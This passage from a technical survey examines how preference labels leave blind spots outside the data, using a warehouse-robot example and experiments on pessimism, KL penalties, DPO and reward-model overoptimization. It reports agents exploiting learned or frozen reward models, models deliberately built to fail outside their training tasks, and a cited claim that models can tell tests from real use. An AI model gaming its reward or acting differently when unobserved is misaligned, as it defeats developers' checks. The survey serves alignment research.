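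The formal result requires the data to cover the best policy. If any policy that is optimal for a wrong reward, among those that stay within the data, falls short of the true optimum by at most $\epsilon$, then a pessimistic agent falls short by at most about $\epsilon$. The agent is also unlikely to leave the data, and this becomes less likely with more data and more pessimism.

The warehouse log has this kind of bias for a user with $w=10$. A pessimistic robot trained on reversed comparisons would choose A, the route this user likes least of the three in the log. It would score 2 points less per run than with C, but it would avoid the 9-point loss on D. The log keeps the robot away from people even though its labels contain no information about people and are wrong about everything else.

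Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. They used 15 datasets from three simulated walking and running tasks, and 15 tasks in which a robot arm manipulates objects. The results depended heavily on the data:

- On hopper and two-legged walker data where longer recordings earned higher rewards, the two algorithms with proven pessimism generally did well with wrong rewards. A popular algorithm called CQL almost always failed with them on the walker.
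- On more varied data from the same two robots, collected by many different policies, agents with wrong rewards generally did worse than agents with the true reward.
- In the third task, a running "half-cheetah", every recording had the same length. Agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation, except where the data came from an expert. There, imitation was enough for expert-level performance.
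- In the manipulation tasks, the two provably pessimistic algorithms generally matched or beat imitation with wrong rewards. Successful recordings there ended in a signal that the algorithms treated as lasting indefinitely, while failures timed out after 500 steps.

One reading of these results is that biased data can be a safety tool. Li and colleagues removed every unsafe step from the datasets of a safety benchmark and ran the two provably pessimistic algorithms on what remained. Except on tasks that involved moving in a circle, the agents performed about as well as the best specialised safe-learning method for each task, although those methods used the full data and were given the permitted level of cost. Li and colleagues call the results preliminary. The approach requires that someone can recognise unsafe steps and that a safe policy can stay within the remaining data, but it doesn't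 require examples of harm. The paper cites medicine, where collecting such examples would mean harming patients.

Good behaviour may not show that an agent has learned a preference. Suppose a developer trains a pessimistic robot on a user's comparisons, and it never goes near people. A robot trained on zero rewards would do the same, so the comparisons may not be the reason. Li and colleagues therefore propose training with wrong rewards as a routine check. If the behaviour barely changes when the developer reverses the labels, it came from the data rather than the labels.

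The distinction matters when the data change. If the developer adds recordings from a building where robots drive among people, an agent that kept its distance only to stay inside its data no longer has a reason to do so. FREEHAND would still avoid D unless the new recordings came with labels, because it is pessimistic about the reward. The algorithms in the survival-instinct study are pessimistic about states and actions missing from the recordings, so unlabelled recordings are enough to make them less cautious.

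Li and colleagues also warn that a dataset's bias may conflict with what the user wants, and that relabelling the same recordings with a better reward can't easily correct it. A pessimistic agent trained on recordings of a fleet that never waits for pedestrians will be slow to learn to wait, however those recordings are labelled.

### Penalising departures from the data policy

Most developers don't compute worst cases. They add the KL penalty described earlier, which makes it costly for the new policy to differ from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Zhu and colleagues present such penalties as a practical substitute for their algorithm when the reward model is a neural network. For a single choice, the policy that maximises fitted reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is

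$$\pi(a)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\hat r(a)/\beta}$$

The penalty still rules out a route the robot never takes. But a neural network rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero, so suppose the robot takes D once in a million runs, too rarely to appear in the log. Suppose also that $w$ is still zero in the fitted model, which therefore scores D at −3.

| Strength of penalty | A | B | C | D |
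|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data policy | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.0001% |
| $\beta=1$ | 40% | 39% | 21% | 0.001% |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 13% | 35% | 52% | 0.008% |
| $\beta=0.2$ | 0.06% | 3.2% | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| $\beta=0.1$ | under 0.01% | 0.02% | 69.4% | 30.6% |

With $\beta=1$, the robot still takes A on 40% of its runs, although the labels clearly show that the user likes it least of the three. With $\beta=0.2$, a user with $w=10$ gets an average of −4.06, close to the best possible. Halving $\beta$ again lowers that average to −6.8, worse than always taking A. This drop can't be predicted from the user's labels, because they don't cover D. The penalty depends on how rare a route is, and both C and D are rare. True pessimism depends instead on how little the labels reveal about a route's reward, which is well understood for C and unknown for D.

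The penalty fails more severely when the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than exponentially, some policies can earn arbitrarily high learned reward while being no more useful than the original model.

For example, suppose the chance that an answer's score is too high by more than $x$ is $1/x^2$. If 1% of a policy's answers are overscored by at least 1,000 points, the policy gains 10 points of learned reward at a KL divergence of about 0.08. Raising the threshold to a million increases the gain to 10,000 points but the divergence to only about 0.22. If the chance were $e^{-x}$ instead, the first policy would have a divergence of about 10, so the penalty would grow about as fast as the gain. Kwa and colleagues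 found that the language-model reward models they measured were consistent with the safer, light-tailed case, but they expect future sources of reward could be heavy-tailed.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with one based on the Rényi divergence, which limits the influence of extreme scores. It proves that a fixed divergence budget prevents unlimited inflation if the tails are "sub-Weibull". This condition allows some tails heavier than an exponential, but not the $1/x^2$ tail in the example.

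The choice of reference policy also matters, because a KL penalty keeps the agent near $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, while the labels are informative only near the data policy. These two policies can be far apart when a developer reuses comparisons from another model. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, construct a problem with three choices in which over half the data cover the best one. A single comparison that happens to favour a bad choice can mislead DPO and several related methods. With a probability of about 10% or more, these methods lose over 0.15 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. This holds for every dataset size from two comparisons upwards, however strong DPO's penalty is.

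In a second example, the starting model is already the best available, and training makes it worse by more than 0.1, with the same minimum probability as in the first example. Rashidinejad and Tian's alternative, POWER, builds the worst case into the reward. It competes with the best policy that the data cover, even if that policy is far from the starting model.

Researchers have also recently studied whether a KL penalty removes the need for explicit pessimism. With this penalty, a learner's error can shrink as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), learners without explicit pessimism are known to reach this rate when the data cover all policies or when the reference policy provides the coverage, though in the latter case the error bound can grow exponentially in $1/\beta$.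 *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes results in which explicit pessimism achieves the $1/n$ rate without all-policy coverage.

For two-player zero-sum games, *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) proves similarly sharp guarantees without pessimism, using a KL penalty and an ordinary least-squares fit. But the data must cover what happens when either player alone departs from the equilibrium, a stronger requirement than covering one good policy. For agents that act over many steps, *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) leaves open whether pessimism is necessary at large temperatures, where the penalty is strong.

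These results measure success by reward minus the penalty, so they don't count it as a loss when a user who would have preferred D never gets it.

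## Evidence from games and simulated robots

The worst-case results above don't show how often trained agents run into these problems. Games and simulators can help answer that, because the researcher knows the true reward. A program labels pairs of clips by their true rewards, and these *synthetic* labels contain no rater error unless someone adds it on purpose. After training, the true reward also measures how well the agent has done.

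### Labels from an untrained agent

Christiano and colleagues normally collected labels throughout training, but in one variant they collected them all at the start, on an untrained agent's behavior. Both versions used 700 synthetic labels for each simulated robot task. On the Atari games, the standard version used 5,500 labels and the variant used 5,000, a difference too small to explain much of any gap in performance.

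The variant performed poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the volleys went on endlessly. An untrained player misses the ball constantly and rarely scores, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and very few won. Christiano and colleagues attribute the variant's failures to changes in the states an agent visits as it learns. Early labels capture only part of the reward, and an agent that maximises that part can behave bizarrely.

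The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of coverage. Labels collected later in training cover skilled play, but they also help correct any errors in the reward model that the agent has started to exploit. To separate the two effects, researchers would need the same number of labels on the behaviour of a skilled agent trained on a different reward.

The data policy here was untrained, so its recordings omit skilled behaviour, whereas the warehouse robot is highly competent, so its recordings omit failures. Suppose a developer has a Pong agent that almost never misses and asks users which of its rallies look more elegant. Their labels would contain almost no information about how bad a miss is, and an agent trained only on those labels might give up points to play more elegantly.

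### A frozen reward model and a new agent

A reward model that worked while labelling continued can fail once labelling stops. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games with up to 6,800 synthetic labels, collected throughout training. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run on each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

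The new agents had a finished reward model from the beginning, but they did not do significantly better than the original agents on any game. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The learned reward kept rising while the game score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation of the reward model only when it was frozen. In normal training, exploitative behaviour soon appeared in the clips being labelled, and the feedback then discouraged it.

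The labels used to train these reward models covered the first agent's whole development, from imitating a human expert to playing well on its own. They were enough to guide that agent, but apparently not a second agent that learned by a different path.

Gaps in the labels may not be the whole explanation. In two of the three games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, poor fitting is an unlikely cause because the reward model's loss was close to the lowest possible. But each clip lasted 25 steps, and a label on a clip doesn't show at which step the reward came. A model can therefore place a reward slightly too early and still predict the labels well. Ibarz and colleagues report that agents can exploit such mistimed rewards in some games. For example, if the reward for picking up a key arrives one step early, an agent could earn it by hovering beside the key without ever taking it. Shorter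 clips might correct that error, but they would give no information about behaviour missing from the recordings.

### Labels from an increasingly skilled agent

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment whose data most closely resemble a competent agent's log. An agent learned to run in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, from synthetic comparisons between clips of its own behaviour. The researchers varied the agent's total training during reward learning, up to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. When the agent trained more between rounds of labelling, more of the clips showed good running.

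They then froze each reward model, ten per setting, and trained five new agents on each. More training improved the original agent but made the new agents worse. The clips in an example dataset from the 8-million-step setting were concentrated at high true rewards, while those in one from the 1-million-step setting covered the range much more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfits to good running and gives an untrained agent little guidance on how to learn to run well.

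This is good evidence that a competent agent can produce less useful training data for a reward model, but it concerns new agents trained from scratch, which have to pass through the clumsy states that the labels omit. A developer who continues training the original agent may not need the reward model in those states until the robot stumbles. The effect may also depend on the task. McKinney and colleagues found no significant increase in failures with longer training in small environments where the reward model had a separate input for each state.

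One of those small environments shows how a gap in coverage can lead to a bad policy. It has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. Agents usually stayed there while the reward model was being trained, so the outer room was poorly covered, and the neural network sometimes gave it spuriously high rewards. Some new agents trained on a single network did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. Averaging five networks removed these failures because their errors about the outer room seldom matched. The average still contains no information about that room, so if the user had liked some corner of it best, five networks would have been no better than one at finding it.

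### Accurate reward models that produce bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested whether accurate predictions of preferences lead to good behaviour. Simulated robots had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch. The training and test runs came from a trained expert, with between 0% and 100% of its actions replaced by random ones. The largest training set had 52,326 labelled pairs from 324 runs, and the test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs.

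| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward | Learned reward of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column shows that the reward model scored the worse policy above the better one in every task. The agents had therefore optimised the learned reward successfully, but that reward was wrong.

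In the feeding task, most of the recorded movement took place in front of the person's face, where bringing the spoon closer to the mouth also lowers the signed difference between their positions. The reward model gave higher reward to a lower signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards and even behind the person's head. In the reaching task, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward, and the arm learned to spin much faster than in any recording.

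These recordings were far more varied than a competent robot's log, but neither an expert nor a robot moving at random spins like that. Only an agent trained on the mistaken reward is likely to behave in a way that would expose the mistake. Increasing the number of pairs of the same kind from 780 to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%, but at reaching only from 4.0% to 10.0%.

Missing behaviour was one of several causes. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the arm's angular velocity, greatly improved reaching. Noise in the labels made policies worse even when test accuracy stayed high. Scratching failed even with perfect labels and all the necessary inputs, and improved sharply only when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched correctly. Without that input, the reward model apparently couldn't learn which combination of position and force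 counted as a correct scratch.

Tien and colleagues also tried two obvious remedies, and neither worked. First, they added a KL penalty, using a second network to estimate how far the agent had strayed from the recordings, but the agent learned to exploit that network too. Second, they added new labels. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the latest policy and compared them with one another and with the old recordings. Test error stayed very low, but the agent still performed poorly. The new runs may have been too few to outweigh the old ones, but the result is a reason not to blame every failure on the original data.

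Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built a set of small grid worlds to study entangled features. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. If every recorded agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water predicts success as well as reaching the goal does, and an agent that learns to keep the water calm instead of reaching the goal can stand still anywhere.

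One remedy was to choose the most informative recordings and have the labeller rank them all. In a version with lava, the average return over five runs rose from 8.7 to 17.7, mainly because fewer runs learned the wrong goal. The statistical evidence was modest, and no method did well on a task that involved finding the right door. This selection can find the few recordings in which an agent stops short of the goal, but only if such recordings exist.

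### Benchmarks that hardly need a reward

Conversely, a policy can do well even when its reward model has learned nothing. Shin and colleagues tested 17 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for training agents on fixed recordings, and replaced every reward with zero or the dataset's average reward. On 12 datasets, performance fell by less than 20% on the scale they used. On one dataset of a hopping robot, agents scored 1,193 with the average reward and 1,152 with the true one. But in a maze where the recorded agent had travelled between random points, the score fell from 104 to about 57.

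When all rewards are zero, the algorithm in these tests imitates the recordings, so it behaves like an expert if the recordings came from one. As in the survival-instinct experiments, a high score on a dataset of expert recordings is no evidence that an agent learned anything from preferences. Shin and colleagues found that random or multi-task recordings make better tests.

This may explain a result in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026). On 12 D4RL tasks, several methods differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, but the resulting policies performed about equally. *ResponseRank* tested simulated robots whose reward models learned from 4,000 labelled pairs collected in advance. By contrast, its method barely changed prediction accuracy but produced better policies, perhaps because the learned rewards gave more useful guidance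 from step to step.

Failures in fully offline experiments are also hard to interpret. *RENEW* (2026) explains that a policy that plans with a learned model of the environment will exploit whatever that model gets wrong outside its data. A bad policy might then come from a wrong prediction about where an action leads, even if the reward model is sound. The failures on Atari, HalfCheetah and the feeding robot don't have this ambiguity, because those agents trained in the actual game or simulator.

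Offline labels can teach new behaviour when the recordings are varied enough. Shin and colleagues took 1,000 random runs of a cart with a hinged pole and used labels that favoured keeping the pole upright. The pole was balanced and in view for an average of 23 out of 200 steps in the recordings, and 111 after training. In a maze, 25 comparisons were enough to teach an agent to take a longer route around a region the user wanted it to avoid. The recorded agent had wandered between random points, so it had probably crossed that region many times.

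*PrefO2O* transfers preferences from labelled tasks to new ones without more human feedback, in some cases to a robot with a different body. It matches or beats methods that use real human feedback on the new task. The method assumes that the tasks share a preference structure that it can learn from the labelled ones. It could therefore transfer a preference for smooth movement from one robot arm to another, but it couldn't infer the warehouse user's view on nearness to people if none of the labelled tasks involved people.

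### Why held-out accuracy cannot detect a blind spot

Developers usually check a reward model by setting aside some labelled pairs and measuring how well the model predicts them. But the held-out pairs come from the same recordings as the training pairs, so two reward functions that differ only on states missing from those recordings get the same accuracy, however large the test set is.

In the warehouse, the models with $w=0$ and $w=10$ would both correctly predict 75.5% of held-out choices between different routes, the most any model could achieve with answers this noisy. But only one of them sends the robot down route D.

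Even if one in 1,000 pairs in the log included D and the model got every such pair wrong, its accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Tien and colleagues measured this dependence on the test data using EPIC, a distance between reward functions that must be computed over a chosen set of behaviour. On the states in the labelled recordings, a large network was closer to the true reward than a small one (0.210 against 0.233). On the states that agents reached while training on the learned rewards, the small network was closer (0.598 against 0.707). A developer choosing between them by held-out performance could easily pick the wrong one.

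A reward model can make large errors outside the data without causing harm. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward model that matched the true reward on an expert's recorded steps but gave quite different values in a changed environment. The paper reports that an agent trained with this model in the changed environment still learned a good policy.

### Testing with a deliberately different policy

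A test that can detect a blind spot needs labels on behaviour from outside the log. One way to run it is as follows:

1. Fit the reward model to the existing labels and choose a *probe policy* that behaves differently from the data policy.
2. Record the model's predictions for pairs made up of one probe run and one run from the log.
3. Have people judge those pairs, mixed with new pairs from the log alone, without telling them which is which.
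4. Compare the predictions with the answers for each kind of pair.

The pairs from the log serve as a control. If the model predicts raters' choices well on those pairs but badly on the probe pairs, careless raters are unlikely to explain the difference.

In the warehouse example, the probe is a robot that takes route D. The model with $w=0$ predicts that the user will prefer D to C 73% of the time. If the user's true $w$ is 10, they will almost certainly choose C every time, but the model gives five such answers in a row a probability of only about 0.14%. Five labels would therefore expose the error, which even a million labels from the log would not reveal. If the true $w$ is 2, the user would choose D 27% of the time, and about a dozen comparisons would usually be enough.

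After a failed test, the developer can refit the model to the old and new labels together. If the refitted model predicts both well, the old labels were consistent with the right answer but didn't rule out wrong ones. If it can't, the model probably lacks a feature or has the wrong form, as with the scratching robot.

The test covers only what the probe does, so the choice of probe matters. The policy trained on the learned reward is a natural choice, because training pushes it toward whatever the model overrates. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) collects comparisons of this kind, though to correct a reward rather than to test one. The method starts with a hand-written reward, trains an agent on it, and compares the agent's runs with those of a reference policy, such as an older controller or one built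 from simple rules. The labels are then used to correct the reward, and the cycle repeats. On a set of tasks known for exploitable rewards, using synthetic labels, the method matched or beat the alternatives tested and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

Such a policy may be unsafe to run, so a developer might test it in a simulator or under supervision. But these precautions can spoil the test. If the warehouse robot tries route D at night, when the building is empty, it goes near nobody. The trip is then the same as route F, which this user prefers to C, so the model with $w=0$ passes the test.

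## Evidence from language models

The reward models in the Atari and robot experiments started with no information about what people want. But developers first train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it about human likes and dislikes, so these models are a harder test of the idea that comparisons can't reveal preferences about behaviour missing from the data.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token, and the trajectory is the finished answer. The data policy is the model whose answers people compared. Because this model gives nearly every token some probability, almost any answer is in its support, so the effective support is what matters in practice.

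### One set of labels, two training methods

Much of the evidence comes from comparing offline training, such as DPO, with the two-stage method that researchers call online. Both start from the same fixed set of human labels, and a reward model, not a person, scores the new answers that the online method generates. Online training therefore adds no information about what people want. If it does better, it has made better use of the labels, but it still lacks human feedback on whatever they don't cover.

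*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training on summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. A preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled the training pairs in place of people. The policies had 770 million parameters, and both methods used the same loss function, which is related to DPO's. Online training generally produced better answers than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Its best result was also higher on all four tasks, though by less on harmlessness and chat.

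Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, found a similar gap on a summarisation task with Pythia, a family of open models. Both methods used DPO's loss. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new training pair. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the share of summaries that another model, GPT-4o, preferred to a human-written one:

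| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Example summaries only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2% | not given |
| Online DPO, starting from the examples-only model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The reward model was trained on the same labels and from the same starting model as offline DPO, so offline DPO evidently did not use all the information in the labels.

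### Is coverage the cause?

Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs global coverage, and they attribute this to the lack of any check on what the new policy does outside the data. They tested this explanation with a hybrid method, HyPO, which keeps DPO's loss on the old comparisons but adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled answers. On summarisation, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a model twice that size. The KL divergence fell from 45 to 27 and from 69 to 49, respectively. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, the length-adjusted win rate on a standard benchmark rose from 28.4% to 30.7%.

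The missing check therefore seems to explain part of the gap. But HyPO still did worse than full online training, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not explain all the advantages of online training.

To test coverage in a different way, Tang and colleagues saved every pair of answers from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained an offline learner on them. This learner had the same data as the online one in a different order, but on most tasks it did little better than ordinary offline training. Performance suffered only when the shuffling was heavy.

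This is good evidence against the idea that online training works better simply because its data are more varied. It is weaker evidence against Song and colleagues' explanation, because a learner trained on another policy's answers is still not penalized for its own strange answers. There were also exceptions. The shuffled data closed much of the gap on the chat task, and they closed it when the learner simply imitated the winning answer in each pair. On two of three tasks, they came much closer to closing it when the policy was larger. Tang and colleagues conclude that coverage alone can't convincingly explain the gap, but coverage could still be one of several causes.

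Better answers didn't help either. When both answers in each pair came from the finished online policy, the offline learner barely improved on its starting model. The learner did better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. This is partly good news for a developer who wants to adjust a competent agent, because the behavior in the agent's own log is close to the policy's at the start of training, though the log becomes less relevant as the policy changes.

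### Simple rewards and superficial wording

Swamy and colleagues prove that in an idealised case the gap shouldn't exist at all. Suppose every reward function the developer considers has the form $r(y)=\log\pi(y)$, where $\pi$ is a policy the developer could train. The offline method picks the $\pi$ that best predicts the labels. The online method picks the reward that best predicts them, which is the logarithm of the same $\pi$, and then looks for the policy that maximises reward plus randomness. That policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

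$$e^{r(y)}=e^{\log\pi(y)}=\pi(y)$$

so the online method ends up with the policy that the offline method found directly. With perfect optimisation, the two methods have the same optima whatever the coverage.

This is consistent with Song and colleagues' theorem. They limit how high or low the reward model's scores can go but don't limit DPO's implied reward, so their two methods choose from different sets of reward functions. The equivalence doesn't remove blind spots, because any policies the labels leave tied are tied under both methods.

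Swamy and colleagues propose that a gap appears in practice because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the reward model can learn to judge well from limited data. The second stage then searches only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas offline training has to search all policies. Consistent with this, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy could pick out the best of several summaries about as well as one of the same size. They also tested other possible causes. Nearly tripling the online stage's training data with extra prompts barely helped, and the gap persisted when both methods used the same penalty for leaving the reference policy.

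Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, show mathematically that learning a reward model can give a smaller error than DPO when the reward is simple. Suppose the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. After $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least of the order of $d/n$, while a reward model built to look for few features can reduce its error to about $k\log d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 5 matter, and ignoring constants, the second error is about 29 times smaller. But if the reward model is too limited to represent what people want and the policy isn't, DPO does at least as well with unlimited data.

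In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this explanation by proving that a policy can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to produce them. In one experiment, they trained a policy's implied reward to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implied reward was right on 99.3% of new comparisons, slightly better than an ordinary reward model, but the policy couldn't generate a single correct cycle. So the difficulty of writing good answers doesn't by itself explain why a policy would be worse at judging them.

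Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each reward depends on wording. An ordinary reward model scores an answer from the language model's internal representation of it, which captures much of the meaning, while DPO's implied reward depends more on the exact tokens. They trained both kinds to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, and both learned this perfectly. On paraphrases of the same answers, the ordinary reward model was still always right, but the implied reward was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had pushed the scores of most paraphrases in the wrong direction.

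### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Swamy and colleagues predicted that the gap between online and offline training would disappear if judging a summary became as hard as writing one. The later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports two tests of this prediction. When the task was to write two-word summaries, online training only narrowly beat offline DPO, 23.2% to 21.9%. When the reward was the overlap between a summary and a hidden reference text, online training scored 0.352 and offline DPO 0.354.

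The two-word test doesn't rule out coverage, because short answers are also easier to cover when density ratios multiply from token to token. The hidden-reference test is more informative because the summaries keep their usual length. But a reward model can't easily learn to predict overlap with texts it is never given, so both policies may have had little to learn from it.

A clearer experiment would keep the task and the answer length fixed and change one thing at a time. If coverage is the cause, the gap should widen as researchers remove labelled answers that resemble the best ones. If wording is the cause, the gap should narrow as they add paraphrases of the labelled answers. If the reward's simplicity is the cause, neither change should affect the gap much, but a more complicated reward should narrow it.

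None of these experiments would measure a blind spot. To do that, researchers need a third group in which people label the policy's fresh answers. The difference between this group and ordinary online training would show how much the old labels left out. Kim, Yun and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a benefit. In their analysis, with enough labels in each round, every update produces a policy whose answers cover the target better than the previous policy's did.

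### When the reward model judges unfamiliar text

An online method relies on its reward model to score answers that may differ greatly from the labelled ones. In the classic study of what can go wrong, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies on a learned reward and measured how far it drifted from the scores of a stronger model that stood in for the truth. Tang and colleagues borrowed this design and found that a policy's win rate first rose and then fell as training moved it away from its starting point. Their preference model also became less accurate during the online run, as the answers became less like its training data.

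Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a limit on this error. If $L$ is the reward model's average squared error on its training distribution, the gap between a policy's average learned reward and its average true reward is at most

$$\mathcal C\,\sqrt{L},\qquad \mathcal C=\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{train}}\left[\left(\frac{D_\theta}{D_{\text{train}}}\right)^2\right]}$$

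where $D_\theta$ is the distribution of prompts and answers under the new policy and $D_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution behind the labels. The factor $\mathcal C$ is the square root of the average density ratio that Huang and colleagues use.

Tang, Chen and He also split $\mathcal C$ into a factor for changed prompts and a factor for changed answers. Suppose medical questions make up 1% of the labelled prompts but 25% of the questions users ask. The prompt factor is then about 2.6, even if the policy answers every question as it did before. A developer who tracks only the KL divergence between the old and new policies would miss this shift.

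The theory assumes that $\mathcal C$ is finite, so it gives no guarantee for behaviour outside the support, but it points to a practical weakness there. Developers often *clip* the KL penalty, capping the log ratio between the new and old probabilities at some value $\tau$ to keep training stable. With clipping, the penalty for an answer that the old policy never gives is at most $\beta\tau$ instead of infinite. If $\beta=0.1$ and $\tau=5$, the penalty is at most 0.5, where rewards range from 0 to 1. A reward model that overrates the answer by more than that can outweigh the penalty.

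Recent measurements differ on how much accuracy reward models lose on unfamiliar answers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.69% when researchers replaced some of the words in the answers with random ones. Some of the loss may be because the altered answers were harder to judge. The survey also cites a drop of up to 7% for DPO's implied rewards on answers from a different model.

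A judge's design can greatly affect its accuracy. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared two kinds of *critic*, a model that estimates during training how well an answer will turn out. One generated text to reach its estimate, and the other output a number directly. The generative critic was modestly more accurate on problems from the training set. On a set of harder competition problems, its average squared error was less than half the other critic's.

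*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) has the strongest evidence that a reward can remain accurate as a policy changes. The researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the reward was a judge's estimate of the probability that each answer was correct. They checked all 25,600 answers from each run against an answer key that the judge had not seen. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy and the gap didn't grow, so the policy had not found a way to exploit the judge.

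These last two studies concern questions with right answers. A capable judge can often work those out for itself, but it can't work out in the same way whether a particular user minds a robot passing close by. The result for calibrated rewards also comes from only 100 training steps with a small policy, and longer training might have revealed errors that this run did not.

### Models built to fail outside their training tasks

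A policy can also fail on new tasks that it has the ability to do. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues built models to fail this way in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). They started with Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, and multiple-choice science questions. Each question had a label, A or B, unrelated to its answer.

The researchers then trained the model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. Afterwards, the model responded as each character about half the time. Next, they used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions but fell from 40% to zero on B questions, because the model now almost always responded as Alice. Training on B questions had the opposite effect. The questions were identical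 apart from the label, so the model hadn't lost the ability to answer them.

A simple model explains the result. Suppose the policy is a mixture of fixed characters with weights $w_i$, each set by an adjustable score $\eta_i$ through the usual exponential formula. Training changes the scores at the rate

$$\dot\eta_i=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $r_i$ is character $i$'s average reward on the training tasks and $\bar r$ is the average for the mixture. Characters that do worse than the best one eventually disappear. If two characters tie for best, the one that started with more weight gains on the other. So if one of them behaves well everywhere and the other only on the training tasks, the reward can't distinguish them, and training favours whichever was more common at the start.

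The effect also appeared with more characters. One version had six labels and 20 characters, each of which answered questions with three of the labels. After training on three labels, the model got about 60% of those questions right and none of the others. In another version, the labels were years, and each character refused questions dated after its cutoff. The model began answering 2025 questions after training on them, and 2026 questions after further training on those, but its accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. Regular training on recent tasks may therefore fail to improve a model's performance on later ones.

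These experiments show that a model can do well on its training tasks and fail completely elsewhere. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers put the harmful characters in by hand. No character answered 2027 questions, for example, so the training had no good behaviour to select. The effect also appeared in larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and when two different reading and science datasets replaced the artificial labels. But Barzdukas and colleagues found it difficult to make all the conditions more realistic at once.

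To apply the result to an ordinary model, we would need evidence that the model already has behaviours that depend on the type of task, and that it can distinguish training tasks from others. It is plausible that models can make this distinction, since Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading models can tell tests from real use. The existence of task-dependent behaviours is harder to establish, but a developer could look for them by sampling many answers to unfamiliar tasks before reinforcement learning and checking whether any group of similar answers becomes more common afterwards.

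### Does pretraining fill in the missing preferences?

The strongest objection to the argument about blind spots is that a pretrained model can already predict much of what people want. It doesn't need a labelled collision to predict that people dislike being hit by robots. Premise 4, that nothing connects rewards in the states the feedback covers with rewards in other states, is then false.

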